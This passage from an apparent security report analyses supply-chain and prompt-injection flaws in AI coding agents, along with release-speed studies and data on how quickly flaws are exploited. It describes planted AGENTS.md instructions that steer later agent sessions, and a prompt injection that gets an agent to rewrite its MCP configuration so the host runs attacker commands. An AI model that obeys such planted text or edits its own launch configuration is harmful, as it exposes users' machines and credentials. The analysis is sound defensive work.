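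Only two of the four vendors, Anthropic and OpenAI, fixed the flaw. Anthropic's release notes for 2.1.179 list nine changes and don't mention the pin, so users who read them to decide whether to update had no way of knowing that the release mattered until AIR published three months later. OpenAI's changelog did mention the verification of plugin versions, which was more helpful to users but also gave attackers a hint at least five weeks before AIR published, while Copilot had no fix. As of September 18, the flaw had no CVE number and none of the four vendors had published an advisory, so counts of CVEs or advisories would miss it.

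An unpinned plugin offers even less protection. Red Hat points out that anyone who reinstalls one gets whatever is on the repository's default branch at that moment. A single malicious change can then reach every later user.

### Flaws in how agents treat a project's own files

An attacker can also put instructions in a project and wait for a developer to open it. In February 2026 the security company Check Point described two flaws in Claude Code that allowed this. Claude Code asks users whether they trust a new folder, but it acted on some of the project's settings before they answered. A project could therefore run commands (CVE-2025-59536) or redirect Claude Code's requests, along with the user's access key for Anthropic's service, to an attacker's server (CVE-2026-21852).

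These were demonstrations, but anyone who opened a malicious project in an affected version was at risk. Anthropic fixed the first flaw in version 1.0.111 and the second in 2.0.65, both before Check Point published its account. Both fixes belong in ordinary code because the mistake was in the order of the program's steps.

Instruction files are harder to deal with because the agent is supposed to follow them. eSecurity Planet's *Black Hat 2026* covers an August demonstration of attacks on coding agents from three companies. The attack on Codex used an AGENTS.md file that could be changed during an automated workflow. Users trusted the file as project guidance, and the workflow had no check on who or what could change it. Text planted in the file can affect later sessions because the agent reads it again. In response, OpenAI hardened its repository workflows and documented AGENTS.md as an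 untrusted input.

That is good advice but awkward to apply, because Codex gives text from AGENTS.md the same role as the developer's own request, and the file would be useless if the agent ignored it. Protecting the file from unauthorised changes is therefore more practical than expecting the model to distrust its contents.

The other two attacks in the demonstration led to more conventional repairs. Anthropic released several patches for Claude Code and assigned CVE-2026-54316 to a prompt injection that could run code and steal credentials. Google gave a bypass of Gemini CLI's command restrictions the maximum severity score, 10.0, and changed the program's rules for what to trust when no user is there to answer a prompt. eSecurity Planet warns that organisations with similar default settings may still be at risk.

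### The dispute over how MCP starts local servers

Vendors accepted that most of these cases were flaws, but they disagree with researchers about how MCP starts local servers. The host reads a command from a configuration file and runs it on the user's machine. In April 2026, OX Security called this mechanism a systemic flaw.

In *It's not a bug, it's spec*, Kwon describes a possible attack in which a user opens a project, a prompt injection in the project gets the agent to rewrite the configuration file, and the host runs the new command without showing a dialog. The missing check is a new confirmation after the command changes. Kwon counts at least 12 CVE records for flaws of the same class, so at least some of these flaws have been accepted as vulnerabilities.

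According to Kwon, Anthropic declined to issue a CVE number for its own tool because rewriting the file "requires explicit user permission". Google and Microsoft took the same position on their own tools. Kwon objects that in practice this permission often amounts to having installed the editor.

Anthropic's answer is reasonable if the user really approved the change. The file exists to list the programs the host should start, and someone who can edit it freely probably has other ways to run code on the machine.

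The answer is much weaker if the agent made the change while it had general permission to edit files. Most people would consider permission to edit a project narrower than permission to run any command, but editing this one file lets the agent run any command. The dispute is therefore mostly about what the user agreed to. A host could settle it in practice, without changing MCP's design, by asking the user again whenever a command in the file is new or different.

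If that check went into the official SDK, new versions of every product built on it could inherit it. If each vendor has to add it separately, some will probably forget, as the developers of OpenClaw's messaging adapters did with sender checks. The framework vendors that rejected reports of tool poisoning also left the check to someone else.

### Who publishes these cases

Most of the reports come from companies that sell security products, and this affects how they present their findings. AIR's Plugin4Shell report states that customers of two AIR products were unaffected. It also calls Plugin4Shell the first supply-chain vulnerability of the AI agent ecosystem, which is hard to reconcile with AIR's earlier finding that attackers could reach 134,000 agents by taking over the repositories behind 925 skills. The flaw is real, though, since Anthropic and OpenAI both fixed it, and a fix from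 the affected vendor is usually better evidence than the number of agents in a headline.

A demonstration can also come close to being an attack. AIR says that it built a malicious skill, which spread and gave it control of over 26,000 agents. The people who installed the skill weren't taking part in a laboratory test, whatever AIR did with that control. AIR is the only source for this figure, but if it is accurate, a new skill can become popular before anyone notices what it does.

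Victims and vendors have their own motives when they describe an attack. Cursor had good reasons to stress that few users were affected and that the break-in started at Fireworks. It also disclosed details that made it look bad, including that its traces contained unredacted credentials, and these are probably the most reliable parts of its account.

Review failures that leave little evidence rarely become case reports. The altered extension in Cursor's marketplace left traces on every machine that ran it and repeatedly contacted an outside server. A more careful attacker could have targeted a single company for ten minutes and then restored the original file. Nobody knows how often that happens, and nobody counts the malicious updates that reviewers stop before release. These cases therefore can't show how often review fails or whether AI tools are attacked more often than other software.

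### What a perfect one-time review would have stopped

The cases show where review has to happen. Even if a reviewer reads all of one version before anyone uses it and misses nothing, the result depends on whether they review the item being installed or opened, or the software that loads it.

| Case | Review of the extension, package or project | Review of the software that loads it |
|---|---|---|
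| Altered extension at Cursor | No, the attacker swapped the file later | Probably, by requiring a check of cached files |
| Leaked Open VSX tokens | No, a thief could publish a new version | No, the tokens were valid |
| Package from the hijacked session | Yes, before installation | No, the installer worked as designed |
| Package published by Claude Mythos 5 | Yes, before installation | No, the installer worked as designed |
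| Plugin4Shell | No, the agent could install other code | Yes |
| Check Point's two flaws | Yes, the settings were in the project | Yes |
| Writable AGENTS.md file | No, if the text arrived later | Yes |
| Rewritten MCP configuration | No, the change came later | Yes, if the reviewer treats it as a flaw |

Reviewing the item itself works in the three of the eight cases where the item was harmful from the start. In the other five, the harmful content could arrive after the review. Review would also have stopped ClawHavoc, a campaign Trent describes in which skills on a marketplace instructed agents to download a program that stole passwords. Real reviewers would do worse, even with items that are harmful from the start, because experienced people often disagree about suspicious skills, as described earlier.

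Reviewing the software that loads the item works better than reviewing the item itself, and four of the flaws it catches are missing checks in an agent or its workflow. This supports the argument that the surrounding software needs as much scrutiny as the model. It also means a company can carefully review every plugin and still be vulnerable through an agent it has never reviewed.

Such a review goes out of date quickly. Claude Code was at version 2.1.179 on June 16, when Anthropic fixed Plugin4Shell, and the altered extension of October 29 was numbered 2.1.313. The extension and the terminal program seem to share their numbering, and if so, the number rose by 134 in 135 days. At that rate, a reviewer who needed ten days to read Claude Code would have finished about ten versions behind, though Anthropic may have skipped some numbers.

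## Studies of release cycles: does shipping faster make software less secure?

Changelogs show that Claude Code gets a new version almost every day and that other popular agents get one about weekly or more often. The best older study of release speed compared a fast edition of the Firefox browser with a slow one and found little difference in security. But new Firefox code spent 18 weeks in development and testing before release, while a recent version of Codex went from first test version to general release in six days.

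### How often AI tools change

In *Claude Code Release Pulse*, AR (2026) counted 28 versions of Claude Code in Anthropic's changelog for August 2026. OpenClaw's *Release notes* list nine releases in September and ten in October. The counts for the terminal versions of Codex and Gemini come from Releasebot's *Codex Updates & Release Notes* and *Gemini CLI Updates & Release Notes*, which copy the vendors' notes.

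| Agent | Period in 2026 | Releases | Releases per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | August | 28 | 6.3 |
| Codex CLI | October 27 to November 18 | 9 | 2.7 |
| OpenClaw | September and October | 19 | 2.2 |
| Gemini CLI (stable versions) | August 6 to October 14 | 11 | 1.1 |

The rows cover different periods, so small differences between them mean little. Claude Code's pace also varies. Anthropic dated releases on seven of the 12 days from October 30 to November 10, or about four a week. Test versions come out much faster. According to Ecosyste.ms, an index of software packages, OpenAI published 670 versions of the Codex SDK between October 1, 2025 and June 18, 2026, or 2.6 a day. Many of these were presumably test versions.

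The number of releases doesn't show how much changed in each. AR counted 56 changelog entries across 27 versions of Claude Code in April 2025, and 735 entries across 28 versions in August 2026. AR concludes that the pace of releases barely moved while their content grew thirteenfold, but the pace probably rose too. Of the 27 April versions, 17 are dated April 2, which AR attributes to Anthropic filling in the changelog for the first time, and only ten came out during the rest of that month.

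MCP changes much more slowly. Its maintainers name each revision of the specification after its date:

- November 5, 2024
- March 26, 2025
- June 18, 2025
- November 25, 2025
- July 28, 2026

The gaps between revisions range from 12 to 35 weeks.

### Security fixes among the other changes

Many of these releases fixed a security flaw or tightened a check. The counts below are minimums, because some release notes are very short and two of the nine Codex releases had no description of the changes.

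| Agent | Releases with a visible security change | How the vendor presented it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, October 30 to November 10 | At least 3 of 7 | Under "Changed" |
| Codex CLI, October 27 to November 18 | At least 2 of 9 | Under "Bug Fixes" |
| OpenClaw, October | At least 3 of 10 | As "security remediations" |
| Gemini CLI, August 6 to October 14 | At least 6 of 11 | Often by naming the weakness |

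On November 9, Anthropic extended Claude Code's path checks for two file commands to commands that give the program's full location. This closed the same kind of gap as those in OpenClaw's command filter, but the change appears in a list of more than 20, near a note about typefaces. OpenAI was similarly low-key about Codex 0.169.0, which keeps a project's settings and MCP servers off in folders the user hasn't trusted. In January, OpenAI's *Codex changelog* did list "closing a policy bypass" among fixes for text display and copying.

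OpenClaw's one-line summaries mention security fixes in three October releases and none in September. The September releases may still have included some, since the notes for a test version in May, *npm openclaw 2026.5.12-beta.1*, list repairs to two missing permission checks only as "Fixes".

Google is the most explicit of the four, with entries that mention prompt injection or unsafe network requests. But the summary of version 0.53.0 in its *Gemini CLI release notes* describes one change simply as enforcing trust and isolation. The detailed list of code changes gives the purpose as preventing remote code execution.

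A company that wants to install security fixes at once and hold back everything else can't reliably identify the fixes from these notes. Clear labels would help, but they would also help attackers, as with Plugin4Shell.

### The honeymoon effect

Programmers have long expected a new release to be at its weakest in its first weeks, because people find the easy bugs first. Clark, Frei and colleagues (2010), in *Familiarity Breeds Contempt*, tested whether this also holds for security flaws. They collected 700 releases of 38 popular products, including Windows, Firefox and the Apache web server, and matched them with vulnerabilities made public between 1999 and early 2008. For each release they calculated

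honeymoon ratio = (days from release to first flaw) / (days from first flaw to second)

In 431 releases (62%), the ratio was above 1, meaning that the first flaw took longer to appear than the second did after it. The median ratio was 1.54. The researchers called the wait for the first flaw the honeymoon, and its median length was 110 days.

If flaws turned up at a steady rate, about half the releases would have a ratio above 1, so 62% is a real but fairly modest effect. It is also less certain than it would be with 700 independent cases, because successive versions of one product share a lot of code and many flaws.

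Clark and colleagues attribute this to the time attackers need to learn a program. In 77% of cases, the first flaw found in a release also existed in an earlier version, so it can't have been very easy to find. The honeymoon ratio was almost twice as high when the first flaw was in new code. The researchers concluded that reusing old code can harm security because attackers already know it.

The honeymoon effect disappears for releases that ship with a flaw that is already public, as roughly a fifth of new versions did. Including those cases cuts the median wait to 83 days and the median ratio to 1.0, so the typical release has no honeymoon. An agent that ships with a known flaw in one of its libraries can't expect a honeymoon either.

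### Firefox's fast and slow editions

A honeymoon could make frequent releases safer if each new version forced attackers to start learning again. Firefox was an unusually good test of this. In June 2011, Mozilla began releasing a new version every six weeks. It later added the Extended Support Release for organisations that wanted fewer changes, which got important security fixes but no new features for about a year at a time. Both editions started from the same code, and the same researchers could look for flaws in both over the same months.

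In *Moving Targets*, Clark, Collis and colleagues (2014) linked public vulnerability records to Mozilla's advisories and bug database. This gave them 617 bug entries for vulnerabilities that became public after the switch. They compared the two editions from version 10 to version 20.

| | Fast edition | Slow edition |
|---|---|---|
| Average lines of code added per release | 290,000 | 4,700 |
| Vulnerabilities made public in current versions | 465 | 420 |

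The fast edition had 465 known vulnerabilities, only 11% more than the slow edition, although about a tenth of its code changed every six weeks. All but 45 were also in the slow edition, so they came from older code that both shared. An organisation that used the slow edition therefore went without new features for most of a year but avoided only about one in ten of the known flaws. Only five of the 45 were in code introduced by the version that was current when the flaw became public.

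The evidence that new code was safe is weaker than it looks, because the data ended soon after version 20 came out. Researchers had had years to study the old code but only weeks to study the newest. If attackers need time to learn new code, many of its flaws would have become public after the study ended. Moving to the next version doesn't remove those flaws, because most of the code carries over. Mozilla also added the new features to the slow edition about once a year, along with any flaws in them.

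The overall rate of disclosure did rise, from an average of 22 vulnerabilities every six weeks before the switch to 30 afterwards. The real increase was probably larger, because two of the later periods in that average were shorter than six weeks and had no disclosures. Clark and colleagues point out that most of these flaws were in older code, which makes new features an unlikely cause. More people may have been looking for flaws. Comparing the two editions over the same months avoids this problem, and it supports a narrower conclusion than the paper's, that the fast edition was not much worse than the slow one.

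In *Rapid releases and security* (2011), Jesse Ruderman, who worked on Firefox's security, gave some practical reasons why faster releases might improve security. Because the next release was only six weeks away, developers felt less pressure to rush in unfinished features, and the security team could hold a feature back with little resistance. Reviews were also spread more evenly, instead of twenty coming in one month. Some protections required changes too deep to add to an old version, so a slow edition missed them even if it got every individual fix.

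Ruderman also warned that attackers could study Mozilla's security patches before users received them. Mozilla put the patches in a public code repository before release, and by default they took 12 to 18 weeks to reach users. Among other changes, Ruderman proposed keeping patches private until three weeks before a release and then testing them for a week at each stage.

### Flaws in the libraries a program uses

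In *Faster Releases, Fewer Risks*, Shafin, Rabbi and colleagues (2025) went further and recommended faster releases to reduce security risks. They studied 203,861 releases of 10,000 randomly chosen packages from Maven Central, a large public collection of mostly Java libraries. For each release, they counted the CVE records for its direct dependencies (the other packages it directly relied on). They then averaged these counts for each package and compared the average with how often the package had a new release.

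Packages with more than ten releases a year averaged fewer than five known flaws in their dependencies, while those with fewer than two releases averaged about 20. The correlation was r = −0.50, so release frequency accounts for about a quarter of the variation in a straight-line model (r² = 0.25).

This doesn't show that the fast-releasing packages were themselves secure. The researchers didn't count flaws in a package's own code, so developers could add a dangerous feature every week and their package would still score well if they kept its libraries up to date. The count also includes libraries used only for testing, and flaws in library code that the package never runs.

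The correlation also does not show that releasing faster caused the improvement. A project with several active maintainers will probably both release more often and update its libraries more carefully. Age could also explain much of the pattern. A package last released in 2015 relies on library versions that researchers have had years to examine, so those versions will have more CVE records even if they were no less secure when new.

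The idea behind the study is still plausible for AI tools. A product with weekly releases can pass on an SDK fix, such as the one for MCP's TypeScript SDK, much sooner than a product with yearly releases, if its developers notice the new SDK version.

### Why the Firefox result may not apply to AI agents

Firefox released a new version every six weeks, but each batch of new code first spent six weeks in development, six being stabilised and six in beta testing. Three batches moved through these stages at once, so Mozilla could release often and still give every change 18 weeks. Releasing more often and shortening that time are separate decisions, and makers of AI tools seem to have made both.

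Tech Dev Notes' *Codex CLI 0.150.0-alpha.1* (2026) dates the first test version of Codex 0.150.0 to August 20 and says that it reworked how Codex runs shell commands. Tech Dev Notes' *Codex CLI 0.150.0* (2026) dates the finished version to August 26, after 13 test versions. Gemini CLI's dated test builds suggest that its code typically took about 15 days to reach the stable version. A tester who needs a month to notice a subtle permission problem will find it only after the code is in the stable version. Short testing does help software with public code in one way, because attackers have only days to study a patch before users can install it.

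Firefox also had many people looking for its flaws. Mozilla had paid outside researchers for vulnerabilities since 2004 and bought about six a month on average. Clark and colleagues cite an estimate that the programme accounted for a quarter of Firefox's known vulnerabilities. If few people examine an agent, its vulnerability count could stay flat because its flaws go unfound.

New agent features also tend to change what the agent is allowed to do. On November 9, Anthropic changed how Claude Code treats mods, a kind of add-on that Claude can write itself. A mod's tool calls no longer trigger a permission prompt, even if the user has set a rule to be asked, though rules that forbid a call still apply. A study like the Firefox one would not count this change because it isn't a vulnerability, but an ordinary update weakened a safeguard for anyone who relied on being asked. Three days earlier,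 Anthropic had made other permissions stricter. A company would have to recheck its settings as well as the code to know what each update allows.

The honeymoon may also be shorter for agent software. Attackers needed time to learn Firefox because many of its flaws were buried in complicated code. Many flaws in agent software are familiar mistakes, such as leaving a path unchecked or identifying a sender by display name, and an attacker who has seen one can look for it elsewhere. AI models can read unfamiliar code much faster than people. Defenders can use the same models before a release, so this doesn't necessarily favour attackers, but a vendor can't count on new code staying unfamiliar for 110 days.

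### OpenClaw as a contrary case

OpenClaw looks like a counterexample to the Firefox result. Nearly all the flaws in its 470 advisories must have been in code less than six months old.

The software did have a honeymoon of sorts, because no advisories appeared until two to three months after the first version. But the first batch came from a coordinated audit, so the quiet period probably ended because people started looking for vulnerabilities, not because they had learned the code.

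It can't be established from OpenClaw that frequent releases caused the flaws, because it has no slower edition for comparison and no body of old code whose flaws could be counted separately. Advisories also became less frequent after February, although developers were making far more code changes by May than in December. If new code were the main cause, the rate of advisories should probably have kept rising.

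A proper test would require an agent with two editions, one that gets every feature immediately and one that gets only security fixes for several months. Gemini CLI has separate test and stable versions, but they are only a couple of weeks apart. Researchers would also need to know which version introduced each flaw and which release fixed it. Clark and colleagues could work this out for Firefox because Mozilla gave every acknowledged flaw a bug number and linked its advisories to those numbers. Fixes with no advisory or CVE number would be missing from the count.

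## How fast flaws are fixed and attacked in 2026, and when to install an update

An organisation that holds updates back for a few days risks an attack on an unfixed flaw in the meantime. *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026) found in a decade of public records that the number of published vulnerabilities more than doubled in 2026, but that the usual time from report to fix and the time from publication to a listed attack hardly changed. These figures cover software in general, of which agents are only a small part.

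### The surge in published flaws

Lbath and colleagues used the public CVE list as of October 31, 2026. It has 89,749 records from January to October 2026, up from 39,638 in the same months of 2025. October 2026 alone brought 16,949 records, almost four times January's 4,302. The share rated Critical or High also rose, from 46% in 2025 to 56% between July and October 2026.

The number of recorded flaws can double without developers making twice as many mistakes, because some newly recorded flaws are old. From July to October, severe flaws at least ten years old turned up at 6 to 11 times the 2025 monthly rate in software whose flaws the researchers could date. Agent software is too new to have such flaws in its own code, but it runs on operating systems and libraries that have them.

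AI tools are an obvious explanation for the surge, but the records can't confirm it. Only 2,290 of the 2026 records (2.6%) credit an AI system with the discovery, and most name no tool. Vendors and projects published 2.8 times as many records about their own software as a year earlier, while outside parties such as bug bounty programmes published 1.6 times as many. Lbath and colleagues suggest that the owners of code have gained the most from AI discovery of flaws so far.

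The surge has also made it harder to tell which flaws matter. The US National Vulnerability Database adds severity scores and other details to CVE records. Since April 15, 2026, the database has given priority to flaws that attackers are known to exploit and to flaws in critical software or software used within the federal government, according to the Center for Internet Security's *Security Stagflation*. Other new records get the lowest priority, with no date set for adding these details. The record for a flaw in a small MCP server would usually be in this group.

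### From report to fix

The repair times come from the Zero Day Initiative, which passes researchers' findings to vendors and publishes the dates. Lbath and colleagues sampled 1,417 of its 14,738 advisories. Among the flaws that vendors had fixed, the median time from report to release was between 96 and 119 days in every year from 2016 to 2026.

The programme's 120-day deadline could keep the median just under 120 days even if vendors' workloads changed a lot, so this stability is less informative than it looks. The deadline gives a vendor that would like 200 days a good reason to hurry, but gives little reason to one that could finish in 60. Lbath and colleagues conclude that vendors have kept meeting the deadline, but a median below 120 days shows only that at least half of the fixed cases met it.

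The median also leaves out flaws that never got a fix, flaws that vendors found themselves and reports that arrived another way. None of the sampled advisories credits an AI system, so they can't show how vendors cope with AI-generated reports. The most recent quarter has the highest median in the series, 148 days, but it covers only six weeks and 28 fixed cases, so the high median could be chance or an early sign of overload.

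Google Chrome's public bug tracker gives a second measure of how fast flaws are fixed. The median time to fix a flaw reported by an outsider fell from 50 days in 2020–2023 to between 36 and 45 in 2026. Reports that credit an AI system took 16 to 26 days. Those reports may be easier to act on, or they may concern flaws that Chrome would have fixed first anyway.

*Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026) measures the time between the day a vendor reserves a CVE number and the day the record becomes public. This measure doesn't depend on a single reporting programme. A vendor normally reserves the number after accepting or confirming a report, so the gap is a lower bound on the time from discovery to disclosure.

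None of these measures includes the time users take to install the fix, which can be much longer. Lbath and colleagues cite Verizon's finding that organisations had fully dealt with only 26% of known exploited vulnerabilities in 2025.

### Which reports get fixed

A median for fixed flaws can look healthy while most reports go nowhere. Lbath and colleagues therefore also compared the share of reports that led to a fix in nine programmes:

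| Programme | How reports reach the developers | Reports | Fixed | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSS-Fuzz | Built into the project's own workflow | 23,907 | 16,952 | 71% |
| Project Zero | Curated | 376 | 351 | 93% |
| Big Sleep | Curated | 87 | 82 | 94% |
| FuzzingBrain | Curated | 62 | 36 | 58% |
| syzbot | In bulk | 8,387 | 2,168 | 26% |
| Patch the Planet | In bulk | 2,118 | 506 | 24% |
| Anthropic, after review by a security firm | In bulk | 1,871 | 464 | 25% |
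| Anthropic, sent directly | In bulk | 3,216 | 165 | 5% |
| XBOW | In bulk | 1,060 | 130 | 12% |

Outside maintainers fixed 58% to 94% of the curated reports but only 5% to 26% of those sent in bulk. Syzbot, an automatic tester for the Linux kernel that predates the use of AI to find flaws, also has a low share of its reports fixed, so AI isn't the whole reason for the low rate among bulk reports.

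As Lbath and colleagues point out, the programmes aren't equivalent. They differ in their targets, in how many of their reports are valid and severe, and in how much time they gave maintainers. Project Zero's count of February 2022 covers reports from 2019 to 2021, whereas some reports in Anthropic's count of November 2026 may have been only weeks old.

Anthropic's two rows are the closest to a fair comparison, because the finder is the same. Maintainers fixed 25% of the reports that a security firm had reviewed and 5% of those sent to them directly, though the reviewed reports could have been older or more serious. Across both rows, 4,458 reports have no fix, and each valid one describes a flaw that someone already knows about.

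Anthropic and OpenAI can scan and repair their own agents much as Google does with Chrome. A volunteer who maintains an MCP server is more like the people who receive reports of flaws in bulk, so fixes for add-ons will probably lag behind fixes for the agents that load them.

### From disclosure to attack

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) adds a flaw to its catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities once it has reliable evidence of an attack. Lbath and colleagues took the flaws that CISA listed within 90 days of their CVE records and measured the gap between the two dates. The yearly median stayed between 2 and 5 days from 2022 to 2026, with no trend. Between 24% and 30% of each year's entries appeared on or before the day of the CVE record.

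Attackers never use most flaws, so this median doesn't mean that they use a typical flaw within five days. It also excludes flaws that CISA listed after 90 days and attacks that CISA didn't list. It measures the time until CISA publishes the entry, which can be well after the first attack.

The median time until someone publishes code that exploits a flaw was 5 days in 2026, up from 1–2 days between 2020 and 2025.

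### Why Mandiant's average is negative

Google's Mandiant describes a much worse situation. In *M-Trends 2026*, Kutscher (2026) reports an estimated mean time to exploit a vulnerability of −7 days for 2025, which means that attacks began, on average, a week before the patch. The mean was 63 days in 2018 and −1 day in 2024, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*.

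Both sets of figures can be right because they measure the time between different events. Suppose attackers begin using a flaw on June 1, the vendor publishes a patch and a CVE record on July 1, and CISA lists the flaw on July 3. Mandiant would count −30 days, and Lbath and colleagues would count +2. CISA's catalogue identifies flaws by CVE number, so Lbath and colleagues' figure can hardly fall far below zero, however early the attack began.

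Mandiant's figure is also a mean, which a few extreme cases can shift a lot. According to *Analysis of 2023 Time-to-Exploit Trends* (matthewnichols, 2024), a post on Google's security forum, attackers used 97 of the 138 exploited flaws disclosed in 2023 before a patch existed. Yet Help Net Security's *Defenders must adapt to shrinking exploitation timelines* gives a mean of +5 days for that year. Exploitation before a patch was therefore already common before the average turned negative.

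The two collections also contain different flaws. Mandiant learns about many attacks by investigating break-ins, and Kutscher presents the −7 days figure while discussing spies who target routers and other network devices. Such attackers have good reasons to keep a flaw secret. The Google Threat Intelligence Group counted 90 flaws disclosed in 2025 that attackers had used before a patch existed, within the range of 60 to 100 seen in recent years.

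AI probably had little to do with most of the fall in Mandiant's average. Lbath and colleagues note that it dropped from 63 days to 5 by 2023, before AI systems were finding vulnerabilities in real software. Kutscher likewise doesn't think AI directly caused the breaches in 2025.

Fast updating can't prevent attacks that begin before a patch is released. Those attacks also make the patch urgent on the day it comes out, because someone is already exploiting the flaw.

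### Other measures that seem to show faster attacks

VulnCheck, a company that sells vulnerability data, keeps a larger list of exploited flaws than CISA. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) reports that the median time from CVE record to first evidence of attack fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in the first half of 2026. These medians are much longer than Lbath and colleagues' 2 to 5 days because VulnCheck includes flaws that attackers first used years after publication.

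The full distribution, in VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026), shows where the change came from:

| Time from CVE record to evidence of attack | 2025 (884 flaws) | First half of 2026 (495 flaws) |
|---|---|---|
| On or before the day of the record, or no record yet | 29.0% | 23.4% |
| 1 to 31 days | 9.0% | 15.2% |
| 32 to 365 days | 25.8% | 31.5% |
| 1 to 2 years | 10.4% | 11.3% |
| More than 2 years | 25.8% | 18.6% |

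The share of flaws attacked within a month barely moved, from 38.0% in 2025 to 38.6% in 2026 (the sum of the first two rows). The median fell mainly because flaws more than two years old became a smaller part of the total. A surge in new records could cause that even if no attacker worked faster, since it would give attackers more recent flaws to choose from.

Garrity also found that about 200 flaws published in the first half of 2026 came under attack within 31 days, in line with 2024 and 2025. The number of CVE records grew much faster, so a new record was less likely than before to describe a flaw that attackers soon used. New entries on VulnCheck's list equaled 2.7% of new CVE records in late 2023 and 1.4% in early 2026.

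Rapid7, another security vendor, does report a shorter time to CISA's list. Its *2026 Global Threat Landscape Report key takeaways* (2026) shows the median time from publication to listing falling from 8.5 to 5.0 days and the mean from 61.0 to 28.5. The large drop in the mean suggests that fewer very old flaws joined the list. Lbath and colleagues exclude those flaws with their 90-day limit. Rapid7's comparison also seems to cover only two years.

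*Certifying Ghosts* (2026) uses data from a project called the Zero Day Clock to show the mean time to exploit falling from 2.3 years for flaws published in 2018 to about three hours for those published in 2026. The 2026 average leaves out all the slow cases, because the data end on July 1, 2026, and it will rise as those cases come in. A flaw published that June could count only if an exploit appeared within a month, whereas attackers have had eight years to exploit a flaw from 2018. Lbath and colleagues avoid this problem by giving flaws from every year the same 90-day window.

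### Attacks on AI tools

The best-documented attacks on AI tools targeted Langflow, a popular open-source framework for building agents. Developers often run it on a server that strangers may be able to reach over the internet.

A critical Langflow flaw, CVE-2026-33017, became public on March 17, 2026. It let anyone send code without logging in, and Langflow ran that code without a sandbox. The security company Sysdig had set up honeypots, decoy systems that record attacks. SC Media's *Critical Langflow RCE vulnerability exploited within 20 hours* (2026) reports that the first attempt came within 20 hours and that an attacker stole data shortly before the 25-hour mark. Paganini (2026), in *U.S. CISA adds a Langflow flaw to its Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalog*, reported the listing on March 26. An organisation that waited for the listing before updating would have been open to attack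 for about a week.

Attackers kept targeting Langflow. VulnCheck's decoys recorded attacks through two more flaws. The intruders collected credentials, probably for services such as OpenAI's and Anthropic's, and installed cryptocurrency miners. Neither flaw was in CISA's catalogue when Garrity wrote. CISA then added one Langflow flaw in July (ThaiCERT, *CISA Adds Four Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities in Adobe ColdFusion, Joomla, and Langflow*, 2026) and another in August (ThaiCERT, *CISA Adds Actively Exploited Langflow, N-central, and Apache Tomcat Vulnerabilities to KEV*, 2026). *Hackers Start Exploiting Critical Langflow Vulnerability* (Arghire, 2026) described attacks on yet another flaw on September 1.

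That makes at least six Langflow flaws under attack in eight months. Updating once wasn't enough, because the March flaw affected versions before 1.9.0, while the one CISA listed in August affected versions up to 1.10.0. eSecurity Planet's *Critical Langflow Flaw Under Attack* (2026) reported more attack attempts in October. In November, version 1.13.0 fixed two more critical flaws, according to The Hacker News' *Critical Langflow Flaws Could Let Unauthenticated Attackers Run Code on Servers* (2026).

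Attackers also target AI products other than Langflow. VulnCheck counted 28 exploited flaws in AI products in the first half of 2026, or 5.7% of all the exploited flaws it counted, including flaws in OpenClaw, LiteLLM, Ollama, n8n and the testing tool MCPJam Inspector. In September, CISA added flaws in LiteLLM, Kestra and Starlette to its list of exploited flaws, according to eSecurity Planet's *CISA Adds 7 Exploited Flaws as Attackers Target AI Infrastructure* (2026).

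The Hacker News' *Hackers Exploit N-able MailAssure Flaw While AI Agents Exploit MONAI Label Zero-Day* (2026) describes attackers using AI agents to take full control of systems through a flaw in MONAI Label, a tool for labelling medical images. The flaw was a zero-day, so installing updates faster couldn't have prevented the first attacks.

These reports don't show that attackers reach AI tools sooner than other software. Garrity's four categories that attackers seemed to exploit fastest include developer tools but not AI products. The 20 hours for Langflow come from a flaw that anyone could exploit over the internet without logging in. An attacker usually can't connect directly to a coding agent on a laptop and has to get the user to open something, so a flaw there may take much longer to cause harm.

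### Installing at once or waiting

A simple model shows how to weigh the risk of a malicious release against the risk of an unfixed flaw.

Suppose a product has f releases a year and each has a chance m of being malicious. S(w) is the chance that a malicious release is still undetected after w days. Someone who waits w days before each update will install f·m·S(w) malicious releases a year on average. If v releases a year contain a serious fix, and a is the daily chance that an attack on an unfixed flaw succeeds, the wait adds about v·a·w successful attacks. The expected yearly harm is

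H(w) = f·m·S(w) + v·a·w

This treats a malicious release and a successful attack as equally bad. It leaves out attacks that happen before a fix exists, since no update policy can prevent them.

The values below are invented, because nobody has measured them for a particular agent:

- f = 100 releases a year
- m = 0.0001, or one malicious release in 10,000
- v = 10 serious fixes a year
- a = 0.0002 a day
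- S(0) = 1, S(1) = 0.1 and S(7) = 0.02

| Wait | Harm from malicious releases | Harm from unfixed flaws | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0100 | 0 | 0.0100 |
| One day | 0.0010 | 0.0020 | 0.0030 |
| Seven days | 0.0002 | 0.0140 | 0.0142 |

With these values, waiting one day cuts the harm by 70%, but waiting a week is worse than not waiting at all. Most of the benefit comes on the first day, while the harm caused by waiting grows by the same amount every day.

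The result depends heavily on a. If a is above 0.0009, waiting even one day does more harm than good. It was probably well above that for an internet-facing Langflow server in March 2026, when attackers arrived within a day. If a is below about 0.000013, waiting a week is better than waiting a day.

The invented value may be too high for an average flaw on a laptop. It gives each unfixed flaw a 0.14% chance of harming a given installation within a week. Attackers seem to use only about 1.4% of published flaws, so the value implies that each flaw they use harms about one installation in ten within a week. That rate is plausible for exposed servers but much less so for laptops.

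The daily chance isn't constant either. CPO Magazine reports that among 2023 flaws first attacked after a patch came out, 12% were attacked within a day of the patch, 29% within a week and 56% within a month. AI could make the first days more dangerous. Lbath and colleagues cite demonstrations in which Claude Mythos Preview turned public patches for browser engines into working attacks within hours. If a were ten times higher in the example above, waiting one day would raise the yearly harm to 0.021, twice the harm of installing at once.

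S(w) is even harder to estimate. A one-day wait would have avoided the altered extension at Cursor, which was available for about 11 hours, but nobody knows how many malicious releases were never caught. Detection also depends partly on other people installing the release first. If everyone waited a week, only scanners and reviewers would examine the release during that time, and S(7) could rise a lot.

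### Letting security fixes skip the wait

An organisation can install security fixes immediately and delay all other updates. If each of the ten fixes has its own release, the wait doesn't protect against harm from those releases, so they contribute 10 × 0.0001 = 0.001 to the yearly harm. The other 90 releases contribute 90 × 0.0001 × S(w). The harm from unfixed flaws disappears, as long as the organisation recognises every fix.

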